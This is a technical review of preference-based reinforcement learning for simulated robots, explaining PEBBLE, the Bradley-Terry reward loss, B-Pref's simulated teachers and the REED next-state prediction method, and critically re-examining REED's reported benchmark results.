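# Teaching preference-based reward networks about environment dynamics: next-state prediction and world-model objectives

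## How a reward network is learned from preferences and why it can ignore transitions

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, on a reward function inferred from comparisons between pieces of its behaviour. A teacher watches two short clips and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward network learns from a few dozen to many thousands of these choices to assign a number to each thing the agent does. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total.

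Researchers turned to comparisons because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe a simulated walker that reached the maximum score on a benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. They trained it to use both legs with 200 human comparisons. Human comparisons take time, so much of the later research tries to learn more from fewer of them.

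One proposal is to teach the reward network about the environment's dynamics, meaning the rule, possibly random, that determines which state follows a given state and action. Standard training does not do this. The agent may take hundreds of thousands of steps, each showing what an action led to, but the reward network learns only from the small share that a teacher has compared. How much this omission matters depends on the details of the standard procedure.

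### From comparisons to rewards

At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ, such as the positions and speeds of a walking robot's joints. It chooses an action aₜ using a rule called its policy, and the environment moves to the next state sₜ₊₁. The state, action and next state together make up one transition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward after each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting less. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the reward network's output, r̂(sₜ, aₜ), replaces the environment's reward.

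The teacher compares segments, which are short runs of consecutive state-action pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method to deep neural networks, using clips one to two seconds long. Their contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or mark them as incomparable, and the researchers discarded the incomparable pairs.

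To turn choices into rewards, the method needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write G(σ) for the predicted return of a segment σ, meaning the sum of r̂(sₜ, aₜ) over its steps. The model then gives the probability that the teacher prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ⁰ as

P = exp G(σ¹) / [exp G(σ¹) + exp G(σ⁰)]

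which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D is the difference G(σ¹) − G(σ⁰). Only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the summed-reward version as the dominant preference model.

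Fitting the network then amounts to binary classification. Let y be 1 if the teacher preferred σ¹, 0 if the teacher preferred σ⁰, and 0.5 if the two were equal. The cross-entropy loss for one labelled pair is

L = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

and training lowers its average over all labelled pairs. If the network puts the probability at 0.73 and the teacher agrees, the loss is 0.31; if the teacher disagrees, it is 1.31. The derivative of this loss with respect to the reward of any one step in σ¹ is P − y, and it has the same value at every step. So a label in favour of σ¹ calls for the same upward correction on all of its steps, whichever of them the teacher had in mind.

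### The PEBBLE loop

Most of the methods discussed below build on PEBBLE, which interleaves reward learning with training the agent. It stores every transition the agent experiences in a replay buffer and proceeds as follows.

1. **Explore.** For the first 10,000 steps there is no teacher. The agent earns an internal reward, the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in the buffer, and so it spreads out over many different states. An untrained agent moves at random, and clips of random movement are hard to judge and much alike.
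2. **Query.** At regular intervals the algorithm draws pairs of segments from the buffer and asks the teacher to compare them. It can draw them at random, but it usually favours pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree, or on which the predicted probability lies close to one half.
3. **Fit the reward.** The algorithm trains the reward network on all labels collected so far, with the cross-entropy loss above.
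4. **Relabel.** The new reward network recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer. Without this step the agent would train on a mixture of rewards from outdated versions of the network.
5. **Train the policy.** The agent gathers new experience and updates its policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse old transitions. After a set number of steps the loop returns to the query stage.

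On the simulated walking tasks, each segment had 50 steps, and query sessions took place every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. The reward network was small, with three layers of 256 units. PEBBLE used three copies with different starting weights, each with its output bounded between −1 and 1. With 1,400 labels from a program that judged by the true reward, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on that reward on three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also served as teachers themselves, and 50 of their comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot a backflip.

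The replay buffer already holds the transition data that the reward network lacks, since each entry records a state, an action and the next state. Soft actor-critic uses all of this data, but the reward network is trained only on the labelled segments. With a budget of 50 labels, each comparing two 50-step segments, those segments contain at most 5,000 state-action pairs, half as many as the agent generates before the first query.

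### What a preference label leaves open

Suppose a robot arm grips a drawer handle in one step and pulls in the next. The teacher prefers this two-step segment to one in which the arm does nothing useful, and the reward network gives the useless segment a total of 0. The network could reward the two steps of the better segment as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). All three sum to 1, so they give the same preference probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the same loss of 0.31, which means the label can't be used to choose among them.

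An agent trained on these rewards could still behave quite differently. Under (1, 0), the agent is rewarded for gripping the handle but not for pulling, so it may never open the drawer. The split the network learns depends on its starting weights, the features these steps share with others, and the rest of the labels. A comparison involving a segment that contains the grip but no pull would distinguish between the splits. Enough varied comparisons resolve most such ambiguities, but many remain when there are few labels. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the result as a reward function that gives the labelled segments the right totals but divides them wrongly among steps, and then fails on behaviour outside the labelled set.

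Limiting the size of the rewards does little to resolve this ambiguity. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the output between −1 and 1 specifically because several reward functions can fit the same preferences. The bounds rule out some candidates, but (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) all lie within them and still can't be distinguished.

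Some ambiguity would remain however many labels were collected. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so no predicted probability changes. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards to an average of zero partly for this reason. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The added constant passes this test when every episode has the same length. It can fail when the agent is able to end an episode early, because a bonus per step then favours prolonging the episode. The drawer example fails the test if the three rewards produce different policies.

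### Three senses of ignoring dynamics

The complaint that a preference-trained reward network "ignores dynamics" can refer to three separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The narrowest version concerns features, the internal quantities that the network computes from a state and an action before it outputs a reward. Standard training does not use unlabelled transitions to shape these features. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trace the problem to the form of the predictor, which scores each state-action pair independently and then adds up the scores. Shuffling the steps of a labelled segment while keeping its label does not change the loss, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. So even on labelled data, training does not use the fact that one state followed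 another. Metcalf and colleagues respond with REED, which trains the features to predict the next state on every transition in the buffer.

A different problem is credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step contributed to the judgement of a whole segment. This is the difficulty in the drawer example. It would remain even if the features described the consequences of each action perfectly, because knowing what gripping and pulling lead to does not by itself show which of them the teacher valued. Any method that divides the credit therefore needs a further assumption. In Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting what comes next are also the ones that mattered to the teacher.

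Finally, the summed-reward model may misdescribe how people compare clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best available ones. If they are right, the fault lies in the loss function, and better features would not remove it.

None of the three implies that the network is too limited to represent outcomes. Suppose the teacher cares about where an action leads, so that the true reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the next state s′. If the environment is fully observed, meaning that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, then a network that takes only states and actions as input can output the average of R(s, a, s′) over the next states that the dynamics produce. For example, if an action in some state topples the robot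 one time in five, and the reward is −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the network can output −0.2 for that state and action. Every policy then has the same expected return as under the original reward, which is why Skalse and colleagues can treat redistributing reward among possible next states, with the average held fixed, as a basic kind of harmless change. The argument fails when observations hide part of the state. For that case, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which reads the whole sequence of observations.

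The standard network therefore has no training signal for outcomes. It can learn the −0.2 only if enough labelled segments contain the action, with falls in about the right proportion, or if it generalises from other actions with similar consequences. The preference loss does not encourage features that group actions by their consequences.

Building dynamics into the reward network may be redundant, because reinforcement learning already has a component that accounts for consequences. In PEBBLE this is the Q-function, a network that estimates the long-run return of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. If the reward network gives fallen states low reward, the Q-function can propagate that information back to the actions that cause falls, and it trains on every transition in the buffer. Metcalf and colleagues argue that dynamics could still help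 the reward network generalise. With 50 labels, it has to score many states that no teacher has judged, and they hypothesise that it will do this better if state-action pairs with similar outcomes have similar representations. They also suspect that people's preferences concern outcomes more than single state-action pairs. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from the mathematics of the loss, so the case for dynamics-aware rewards rests on experiments.

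### Benchmarks, simulated teachers and rival methods

Those experiments mostly use two collections of simulated robot tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite provides locomotion tasks, usually with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a running "cheetah". Meta-World provides 50 manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. The manipulation tasks need far more labels. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE at most 1,400 labels on locomotion, but between 2,500 and 50,000 on Meta-World.

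In most of these experiments the teacher is a program too. It labels segments using the true reward function, which the agent cannot access. Such a teacher is fast and free, and it lets researchers measure exactly how well the agent does on the true task. It is also implausibly reliable, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark with six teachers, five of which each depart from the ideal in one respect.

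| Teacher | How it labels a pair of segments | Setting in B-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the segment with the larger true return | No errors |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither segment reaches a minimum return | Minimum of 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch of that length |
| Myopic | Compares returns in which later steps weigh more | Weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, counting back from the end |
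| Equal | Answers "equal" if the two returns are close | Same 10% threshold, applied to the difference |
| Mistake | Follows the oracle, then sometimes flips the label | 10% of labels flipped |
| Noisy | Chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward | True returns enter the formula unscaled |

Some of these settings are much harsher than others. On a segment of 50 steps, the myopic teacher places about 65% of the total weight on the last ten. The noisy teacher, which B-Pref lists as "Stoc", picks the better segment 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and more than 99% of the time when they differ by 5, so its errors fall mainly on close pairs. The mistake teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. The equal teacher is hardly a handicap, because with segments of 50 steps and episodes of about 1,000, its threshold is 0.5% of an average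 episode's return. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, keeps the same rule and the same 10% setting.

Papers also define the skip teacher slightly differently. Metcalf and colleagues describe one that discards a random 10% of queries, whereas the original discards pairs in which neither clip shows anything worth preferring, so results for "skip" are not strictly comparable between papers.

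Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with all six teachers. It performed fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often poorly with the mistake and noisy ones. Softening the labels, a common protection against errors in classification, helped only marginally. The obvious goals for later methods were therefore to use fewer labels and to tolerate wrong ones better.

The usual yardstick is the normalized return. B-Pref defines it as

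normalized return = average return of the agent trained on preferences / average return of an agent trained on the true reward

with both returns measured by the true reward. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by learning from comparisons. On manipulation tasks B-Pref reports the success rate instead. Metcalf and colleagues use a variant that takes the ratio throughout training and averages it, which mixes the speed of learning with its end point. An agent whose ratio climbs from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.0 over three checkpoints scores 0.6 on this measure, although it finishes level with its rival. The ratio can also exceed 1, if the learned reward happens to be easier to learn from than the true one.

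The protocol has changed little. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) still uses a scripted teacher that prefers the larger true return, a budget of 500 queries, query selection by disagreement among reward networks, and unsupervised exploration before the first query.

Teaching the reward network about dynamics is one way to reduce the number of labels needed. Three others recur as baselines, all built on PEBBLE. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) has the reward network label further segment pairs when its predictions are confident enough, and randomly trims labelled segments to create extra training examples. RUNE (Liang and colleagues) gives the agent a bonus for visiting state-action pairs on which the copies of the reward network disagree. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) adjusts the reward network according to how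 well the Q-function trained on its rewards predicts the teacher's labels. Because the Q-function learns from transitions, some information about dynamics reaches the reward indirectly.

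## Training the reward network to predict the next state

REED adds a training phase to the PEBBLE loop. Before each round of questions to the teacher, the reward network learns to predict a representation of the next state from the current state and action, using transitions in the replay buffer. It then learns rewards from the teacher's comparisons, starting from the features it gained by prediction. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the method, and Metcalf and colleagues later gave a fuller account.

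Metcalf and colleagues offer a third hypothesis, in addition to the ideas that people judge outcomes and that features trained on prediction help the reward generalise. They suggest that a network trained on everything the agent has experienced should give more stable reward estimates from one update to the next. Stability matters because the agent keeps learning while the reward network changes, so large changes in the estimates can undo what it has learned.

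### Self-predictive representations

The prediction task comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* for agents that learn an Atari game from about two hours of play. With so little experience, the reward alone is a weak signal for training a network to interpret images. They therefore also trained the agent's encoder, which turns the screen into a vector of features, to predict its own future output. A transition model predicts the following vector from the current vector and the next action, and repeats this for up to five steps. Because it predicts features instead of pixels, it does not have to reproduce every detail of the screen.

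The prediction targets come from a second copy of the encoder. Its weights are a moving average of the first copy's weights, and training does not adjust them directly. Schwarzer and colleagues add the prediction loss, with a weight of 2, to the loss that trains the Q-function.

Across 26 games, Schwarzer and colleagues report a median score of 0.415, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The same agent without the prediction task scored 0.346. When the agent predicted only one step ahead, the median fell to 0.301, but the mean rose from 0.480 to 0.570. This mixed result is relevant to REED, which predicts one step ahead in most of its experiments.

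REED changes several other parts of the method as well.

| | Self-predictive representations | REED |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the features | Q-function | Reward network |
| Where the action enters | Transition model, after the shared encoder | Shared state-action encoder |
| Steps ahead | Up to 5 | 1, or 5 for Meta-World images |
| Source of the targets | Moving-average copy of the encoder, or its current weights | Current weights of the encoder |
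| Combination with the main task | Both losses added together | Separate training phases |

Moving the action into the shared encoder adapts the method to reward learning. A reward network scores a state and an action together, so its features should reflect what the action does in that state.

### Inside the network

PEBBLE's reward network joins the raw state and action into one input. In REED, Metcalf and colleagues instead encode states and actions separately and combine them afterwards, because the target must represent the next state alone. The action the agent takes in that next state should not affect the target, since that action depends on the policy and not on how the environment responded to the previous action.

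For the simulated walker, when the network receives joint positions and speeds instead of images, one prediction works as follows.

1. The state encoder, a single layer, turns the state sₜ into a vector of 20 numbers. A separate action encoder turns the action aₜ into 10 numbers.
2. A fusion network joins the two vectors and passes the result through three layers of 256 units. Its output is the state-action representation.
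3. A linear layer predicts the 20-number vector of the next state from this representation.
4. A further linear layer, the projection head, compresses the prediction to 5 numbers. With one of the two losses, another linear layer, the prediction head, then transforms these 5 numbers.
5. The state encoder and the projection head also process the actual next state sₜ₊₁, which gives the target of 5 numbers.

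Every layer after the fusion network is linear. Several linear layers can do no more than a single one, so the prediction can only be accurate if the state-action representation already contains the relevant information in a form a linear layer can use. Metcalf and colleagues chose a simple predictor for this reason, since a deep one could learn the effects of actions in its own layers without changing the shared features.

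The reward network uses the same state encoder, action encoder and fusion network. It adds one linear layer that turns the 256 features into a single number, bounded as in PEBBLE. It computes rewards without the layers that predict and project the next state.

Almost all of the reward network is therefore shared. For the walker, the fusion network has about 139,500 parameters, while the layer that outputs the reward has 257. Each of PEBBLE's three reward networks has its own prediction network.

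### Two ways to score a prediction

Metcalf and colleagues test two losses, which they call distillation and contrastive. Both measure how closely the projected prediction p points in the same direction as the projected target q, using cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = p · q / (|p| |q|)

This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

The distillation loss is

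L = −cos(p, sg(q))

where sg stands for stop-gradient. It means that training treats q as fixed and adjusts the network only through p. The target still changes over time, because the same state encoder produces it and that encoder keeps learning.

Suppose the prediction is (0.6, 0.8) and the target is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, and the loss is its negative, −0.6. If training changes the prediction to (0.96, 0.28), the loss falls to −0.96. The lowest possible loss is −1. A prediction of (3, 4) would give the same loss as (0.6, 0.8), because the loss depends only on the vectors' directions.

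Because the cosine ignores length, the network can't reduce the loss by shrinking every vector towards zero, as it could with an ordinary squared error. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced the cosine with a squared error, their agent's median score dropped to 0.040, barely better than random play.

The contrastive loss instead poses a multiple-choice question: which of the next states in this batch followed from this state and action? Let cₖ be the cosine between the prediction and candidate k, and let c* be its cosine with the true next state. Then

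L = −log [exp(c*/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ)]

where the sum runs over all candidates, including the true one. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect that probability. (The formula printed by Metcalf and colleagues appears to leave the true next state out of the sum. The version here follows the standard loss that they name, NT-Xent, simplified to one candidate per transition.)

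In a batch with three candidates, the prediction might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true next state and 0.8 and 0.5 with the other two. At a temperature of 1, the true state gets a probability of only 0.39. REED uses a temperature of 0.005, so the gap of 0.1 between the best two candidates becomes 0.1/0.005 = 20, and the odds between them become e²⁰, or about 485 million to one. The loss is then practically zero. If a wrong candidate led by the same 0.1, the loss would be about 20.

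Such a low temperature helps when the candidates look alike, because small differences in cosine similarity still affect the loss. A gap of 0.01 gives the true next state odds of about 7 to 1 against a single wrong candidate, a probability of 0.88. In a batch of 128 with 127 equally close wrong candidates, the probability falls to 0.055, and the network has to separate the states further. However, two nearly identical next states can produce a large loss even if confusing them would not affect any reward.

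### The training loop and the shared encoder

Metcalf and colleagues insert REED into the PEBBLE loop just before the algorithm queries the teacher. The queries occur every 20,000 steps for the walker and cheetah, every 30,000 for the quadruped and every 5,000 on Meta-World.

1. Add the transitions in the replay buffer to the data for the prediction task.
2. Train the prediction network on small batches of these transitions, using one of the two losses.
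3. Copy the shared encoders into the reward network.
4. Query the teacher and train the reward network on the preference labels, then continue as in PEBBLE.

The algorithm trains the encoders on next-state prediction before it queries the teacher, so they have already learned from the newest experience when it selects segments to show the teacher. This selection matters most when labels are few. With a budget of 50 queries, the teacher answers only 5 per session.

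The main text is not entirely clear about step 4. It says that the state-action representation and a linear layer are used to solve the preference task, which could mean that the encoders stay fixed and the preference labels train only the final layer. For the walker, that layer has 257 parameters. The algorithm and the code published with the paper suggest that the labels also train the encoders, because the preference loss applies to all parameters of the reward network, including the shared ones, and the reward network's code contains no stop-gradient. In REED, the labels can therefore change the features that the encoders first learned through next-state prediction.

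The published algorithm does not specify whether the encoders keep the changes made by training on preference labels. It copies the encoders from the prediction network to the reward network, but never back. If the two networks hold separate copies, each new session overwrites those changes, and the reward network has to relearn them from the stored comparisons. If the networks share the same parameters in memory, the changes carry over, and the next round of prediction training starts from them.

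In either case, training alternates between the two tasks, so REED's encoder can change a great deal to make prediction easier before the preference loss has any effect. In the original Atari method, each update combines the prediction loss with the reinforcement learning loss, so the encoder is always trained on both.

### Representation collapse

The easiest way to predict the next state's representation is to make all representations the same. If the state encoder outputs (1, 0) for every state, the predictor can output (1, 0) for every state and action. The cosine similarity is then always 1 and the distillation loss reaches its minimum of −1, but the features contain no information about the state. This failure is called representation collapse.

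The distillation loss does not rule out a constant representation. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a constant representation predicts the next representation perfectly. They conclude that this objective must be paired with another, such as predicting the reward. REED pairs it with the preference loss, but that loss is absent during the prediction phase.

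The main protection is the stop-gradient. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested its effect with SimSiam, the image-learning method from which REED takes its distillation loss. SimSiam trains a network to predict the representation of one altered copy of a picture from that of another copy, while REED uses consecutive states instead. With the stop-gradient, a simple classifier trained on SimSiam's features recognised 67.7% of images across 1,000 categories. Without it, the loss quickly reached −1 and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level. Removing the prediction head also reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

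The constant solution still has the lowest possible loss, so it is not obvious why this works. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* for a simplified case with linear features and a predictor that is always the best possible one for the current features. This predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the features, because otherwise a better predictor would exist. With the target held fixed, the update to the features depends only on these errors, so it is at right angles to the existing features and rotates them without shrinking or merging them. In simulations on 100 random environments, the features began to merge when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

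REED meets these conditions only approximately. Its encoder is a nonlinear network, and its predictor learns by gradient steps alongside the encoder instead of being solved exactly each time. The linear predictor should help, since a small predictor can adapt faster than a deep encoder. For images, however, *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) reports that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with the stop-gradient.

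Separate training phases may add to the risk of collapse. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their Atari agents learned well with the current encoder as the target, provided that they also altered the images at random. A related image method had failed with this kind of target, and they suggest that their agents succeeded because the reinforcement learning loss discouraged collapse. REED also uses the current encoder for its targets, but it applies no other loss at the same time. A natural experiment would be to test whether a combined loss makes REED more stable.

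### Why Meta-World collapsed

Metcalf and colleagues report that the distillation version frequently collapsed on Meta-World when the network received states instead of images, and they give no scores for that setting. The encoder produced the same output for every state, and the predictions ignored the action. They attribute this to the similarity of the state observations, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 in the replay buffer. In these tasks, the arm moves slowly and much of the scene stays the same.

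A rough calculation shows how little the network could gain from telling such states apart. If many vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.9 with one another, their mean has a length of √0.9, or about 0.95. A prediction that always points along this mean therefore has an average cosine of about 0.95 with the individual vectors. Its distillation loss is about −0.95, so a perfect predictor could improve on it by only about 0.05. The calculation is rough because the loss compares encoded and projected vectors, whose similarity can differ from that of the raw observations.

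The contrastive loss avoids this failure. If every state has the same representation, every candidate has the same cosine similarity to the prediction, and the true next state gets a probability of 1/N in a batch of N candidates. With 128 candidates the loss is log 128, or 4.85, far above its minimum of zero. Chen and He note that in image learning, comparing each example with others rules out constant outputs as a solution. The contrastive version did not collapse on Meta-World.

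Even if the features do not collapse, they may not describe the effects of actions. If the other candidates come from different moments in training, the network could identify the true next state by its resemblance to the current one, without using the action. Candidates that followed different actions from similar states would make a better test.

Image observations were less alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.7. By the same calculation, a constant prediction would reach a loss of −0.84, leaving about three times as much room for improvement. Metcalf and colleagues saw no collapse on images with either loss. The lower similarity may not be the only reason, because the image version also has a deeper, nonlinear projection head and predicts further ahead on Meta-World.

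A low loss doesn't rule out collapse, since a constant encoder scores as well as a perfect predictor. Chen and He checked for collapse by measuring how much the normalised outputs varied across images. If the outputs point in all directions equally, each of their d numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For REED's 5-number vectors this would be about 0.45, and a value near zero would indicate collapse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) also found that a lower loss didn't mean better representations in a small digit classifier, where the stop-gradient kept the representations of different labels apart but the training loss ended higher than without it.

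### Slow movement, repeated data and computing cost

Even without collapse, the network learns little from predicting the next state in a slow environment. If the arm barely moves between two observations, copying the current state is already a good prediction. Metcalf and colleagues therefore had the network predict five steps ahead for Meta-World images, which gives actions more time to have a visible effect. With state observations, predicting further ahead made no real difference, so they used one step.

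A longer gap makes it harder to say what the network learns. The Atari method feeds every intermediate action into its transition model, whereas the published REED code makes a single prediction from one state and one action. If the five-step version works the same way, the network does not receive the four actions in between. It can only predict their typical effect under the policies that filled the buffer, so its features would reflect those policies as well as the environment's dynamics.

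An agent that learns slowly fills its buffer with similar transitions, and the encoder can overfit to them after many passes. Metcalf and colleagues found that this could make the reward network worse at predicting preferences. For the task of sweeping an object into a hole, they ran the prediction phase only at every fifth reward update. With state observations, they also used 5 passes per phase on this task, compared with 20 on the locomotion tasks. More unlabelled data may therefore not always be better, because variety also matters, and the amount of prediction training needs some tuning for each task.

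REED needs fewer labels but more computation, which Metcalf and colleagues list as a limitation. With the walker settings, it makes 20 passes over the data in batches of 12. If each pass covers the whole buffer, 100,000 stored transitions require about 167,000 gradient steps in one session for each of the three networks. The computation per session grows as the buffer fills, even if the number of labels per session stays the same. The extra computation is limited to training, because the reward network doesn't need the prediction layers to compute a reward.

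## Tests of next-state prediction: fewer labels, wrong labels and control experiments

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, with programs supplying the preference labels. On locomotion, REED needs far fewer labels, but on two of three tasks the reduction is less than the tenfold one they claim. On manipulation, the gains are smaller, and one of their control experiments suggests that next-state prediction contributes little to those gains.

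The locomotion tasks are walker-walk, quadruped-walk and cheetah-run, with budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels, or up to 2,000 for the quadruped. For budgets up to 1,000, the teacher answers in ten sessions, so a smaller budget means fewer questions per session rather than an earlier stop. The main manipulation tasks are pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, with 2,500 to 20,000 labels. Each setting has ten runs with different random seeds. The experiments use all six B-Pref teachers when the network receives states, but only the error-free oracle when it receives images.

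Scores are normalized returns averaged over all of training. REED had an advantage in tuning. Metcalf and colleagues list different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of training passes for different tasks, while the rival methods kept their published settings. With a human teacher, trying several settings would require more labels.

The main text gives all segments 50 steps, but the list of settings gives 25 for Meta-World. The published settings for button press also allow at most half of the 20,000-label budget, because a session every 5,000 steps in a 500,000-step run gives at most 100 sessions of 100 questions each. The smaller budgets shrink by about the same factor, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but the true label counts on this task may be half the stated ones.

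### Results with the same number of labels

The table shows the main results with state observations and the oracle teacher.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 (doubtful) |
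| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
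| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gains on locomotion with 50 labels are large. On walker-walk, distillation REED scores three times as high as PEBBLE, a difference of 0.45. The standard deviation across ten runs is 0.24 for REED and 0.10 for PEBBLE, so the standard error of the difference is only about 0.08. With 500 labels, the advantage shrinks on the walker and almost disappears on the cheetah, where PEBBLE already does well.

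For quadruped-walk with 50 labels, the main results table of Metcalf and colleagues lists contrastive REED at 0.31 and Meta-Reward-Net at 0.83, but their appendix lists contrastive REED at 0.83, with the same standard deviation of 0.12. The abstract also lists REED at 83%. The higher figure is more consistent with contrastive REED's scores on this task with the skip, myopic and equal teachers, which are between 0.65 and 0.80. The main table probably has the two cells swapped, in which case Meta-Reward-Net scored 0.31, less than plain PEBBLE.

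The swap affects the comparison between methods because the printed averages include it. Over all ten rows, contrastive REED averages 0.64 and Meta-Reward-Net averages 0.57. Exchanging the two cells changes these averages to 0.69 and 0.52. The printed average of 0.47 for distillation REED is also misleading, because it counts the four collapsed settings as zero. On the six locomotion rows alone, distillation REED averages 0.80, compared with 0.52 for PEBBLE and 0.61 for SURF.

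REED's lead over the rival methods is clearest on locomotion with few labels. With 500 labels on the quadruped, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net match REED's score of 1.10. On manipulation, SURF is ahead of contrastive REED by at most 0.04 in three of the four settings and behind by 0.09 in the other. Metcalf and colleagues point out that REED could be combined with any of these methods, because REED and the other methods change different parts of the procedure, but they did not test a combination.

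### The claim of ten times fewer labels

The abstract states that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing approaches with 500 on all three locomotion tasks. The conclusion repeats this tenfold difference in labels for PEBBLE across experimental conditions. The published scores for the oracle teacher allow seven such comparisons. Each comparison here uses the better score from REED's two losses, which favours REED.

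| REED labels against PEBBLE labels | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 500 | 0.66 against 0.74 | 0.70 against 0.86 | 0.83 against 0.56 |
| 100 against 1,000 | 0.78 against 0.85 | 0.69 against 0.87 | 0.78 against 0.86 |
| 200 against 2,000 | not tested | not tested | 0.95 against 0.94 |

REED matches or beats PEBBLE in two of the seven comparisons, both on the quadruped. Its shortfall on the walker is small enough to be chance, since the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.1. The shortfalls of 0.16 and 0.18 on the cheetah are less likely to be chance. These results don't show that REED is much worse than PEBBLE trained on ten times as many labels, but they don't establish equal performance either.

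A more informative figure is the number of labels PEBBLE would need to match REED with 50. Linear interpolation between PEBBLE's published scores gives about 370 for the walker, 200 for the cheetah and 950 for the quadruped, or about 650 for the quadruped with the distillation loss. PEBBLE would therefore need roughly 7 times as many labels as REED for the walker, 4 times as many for the cheetah and 13 to 19 times as many for the quadruped. These estimates are rough, especially for the quadruped, where PEBBLE's score hardly changes between 200 and 500 labels, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in labels.

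The comparison with "existing approaches" is even weaker if it includes the rival methods. On the quadruped, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net reach 1.10 with 500 labels, well above REED with 50. On the cheetah, however, REED scores 0.70 with 50 labels, higher than SURF and RUNE with 500.

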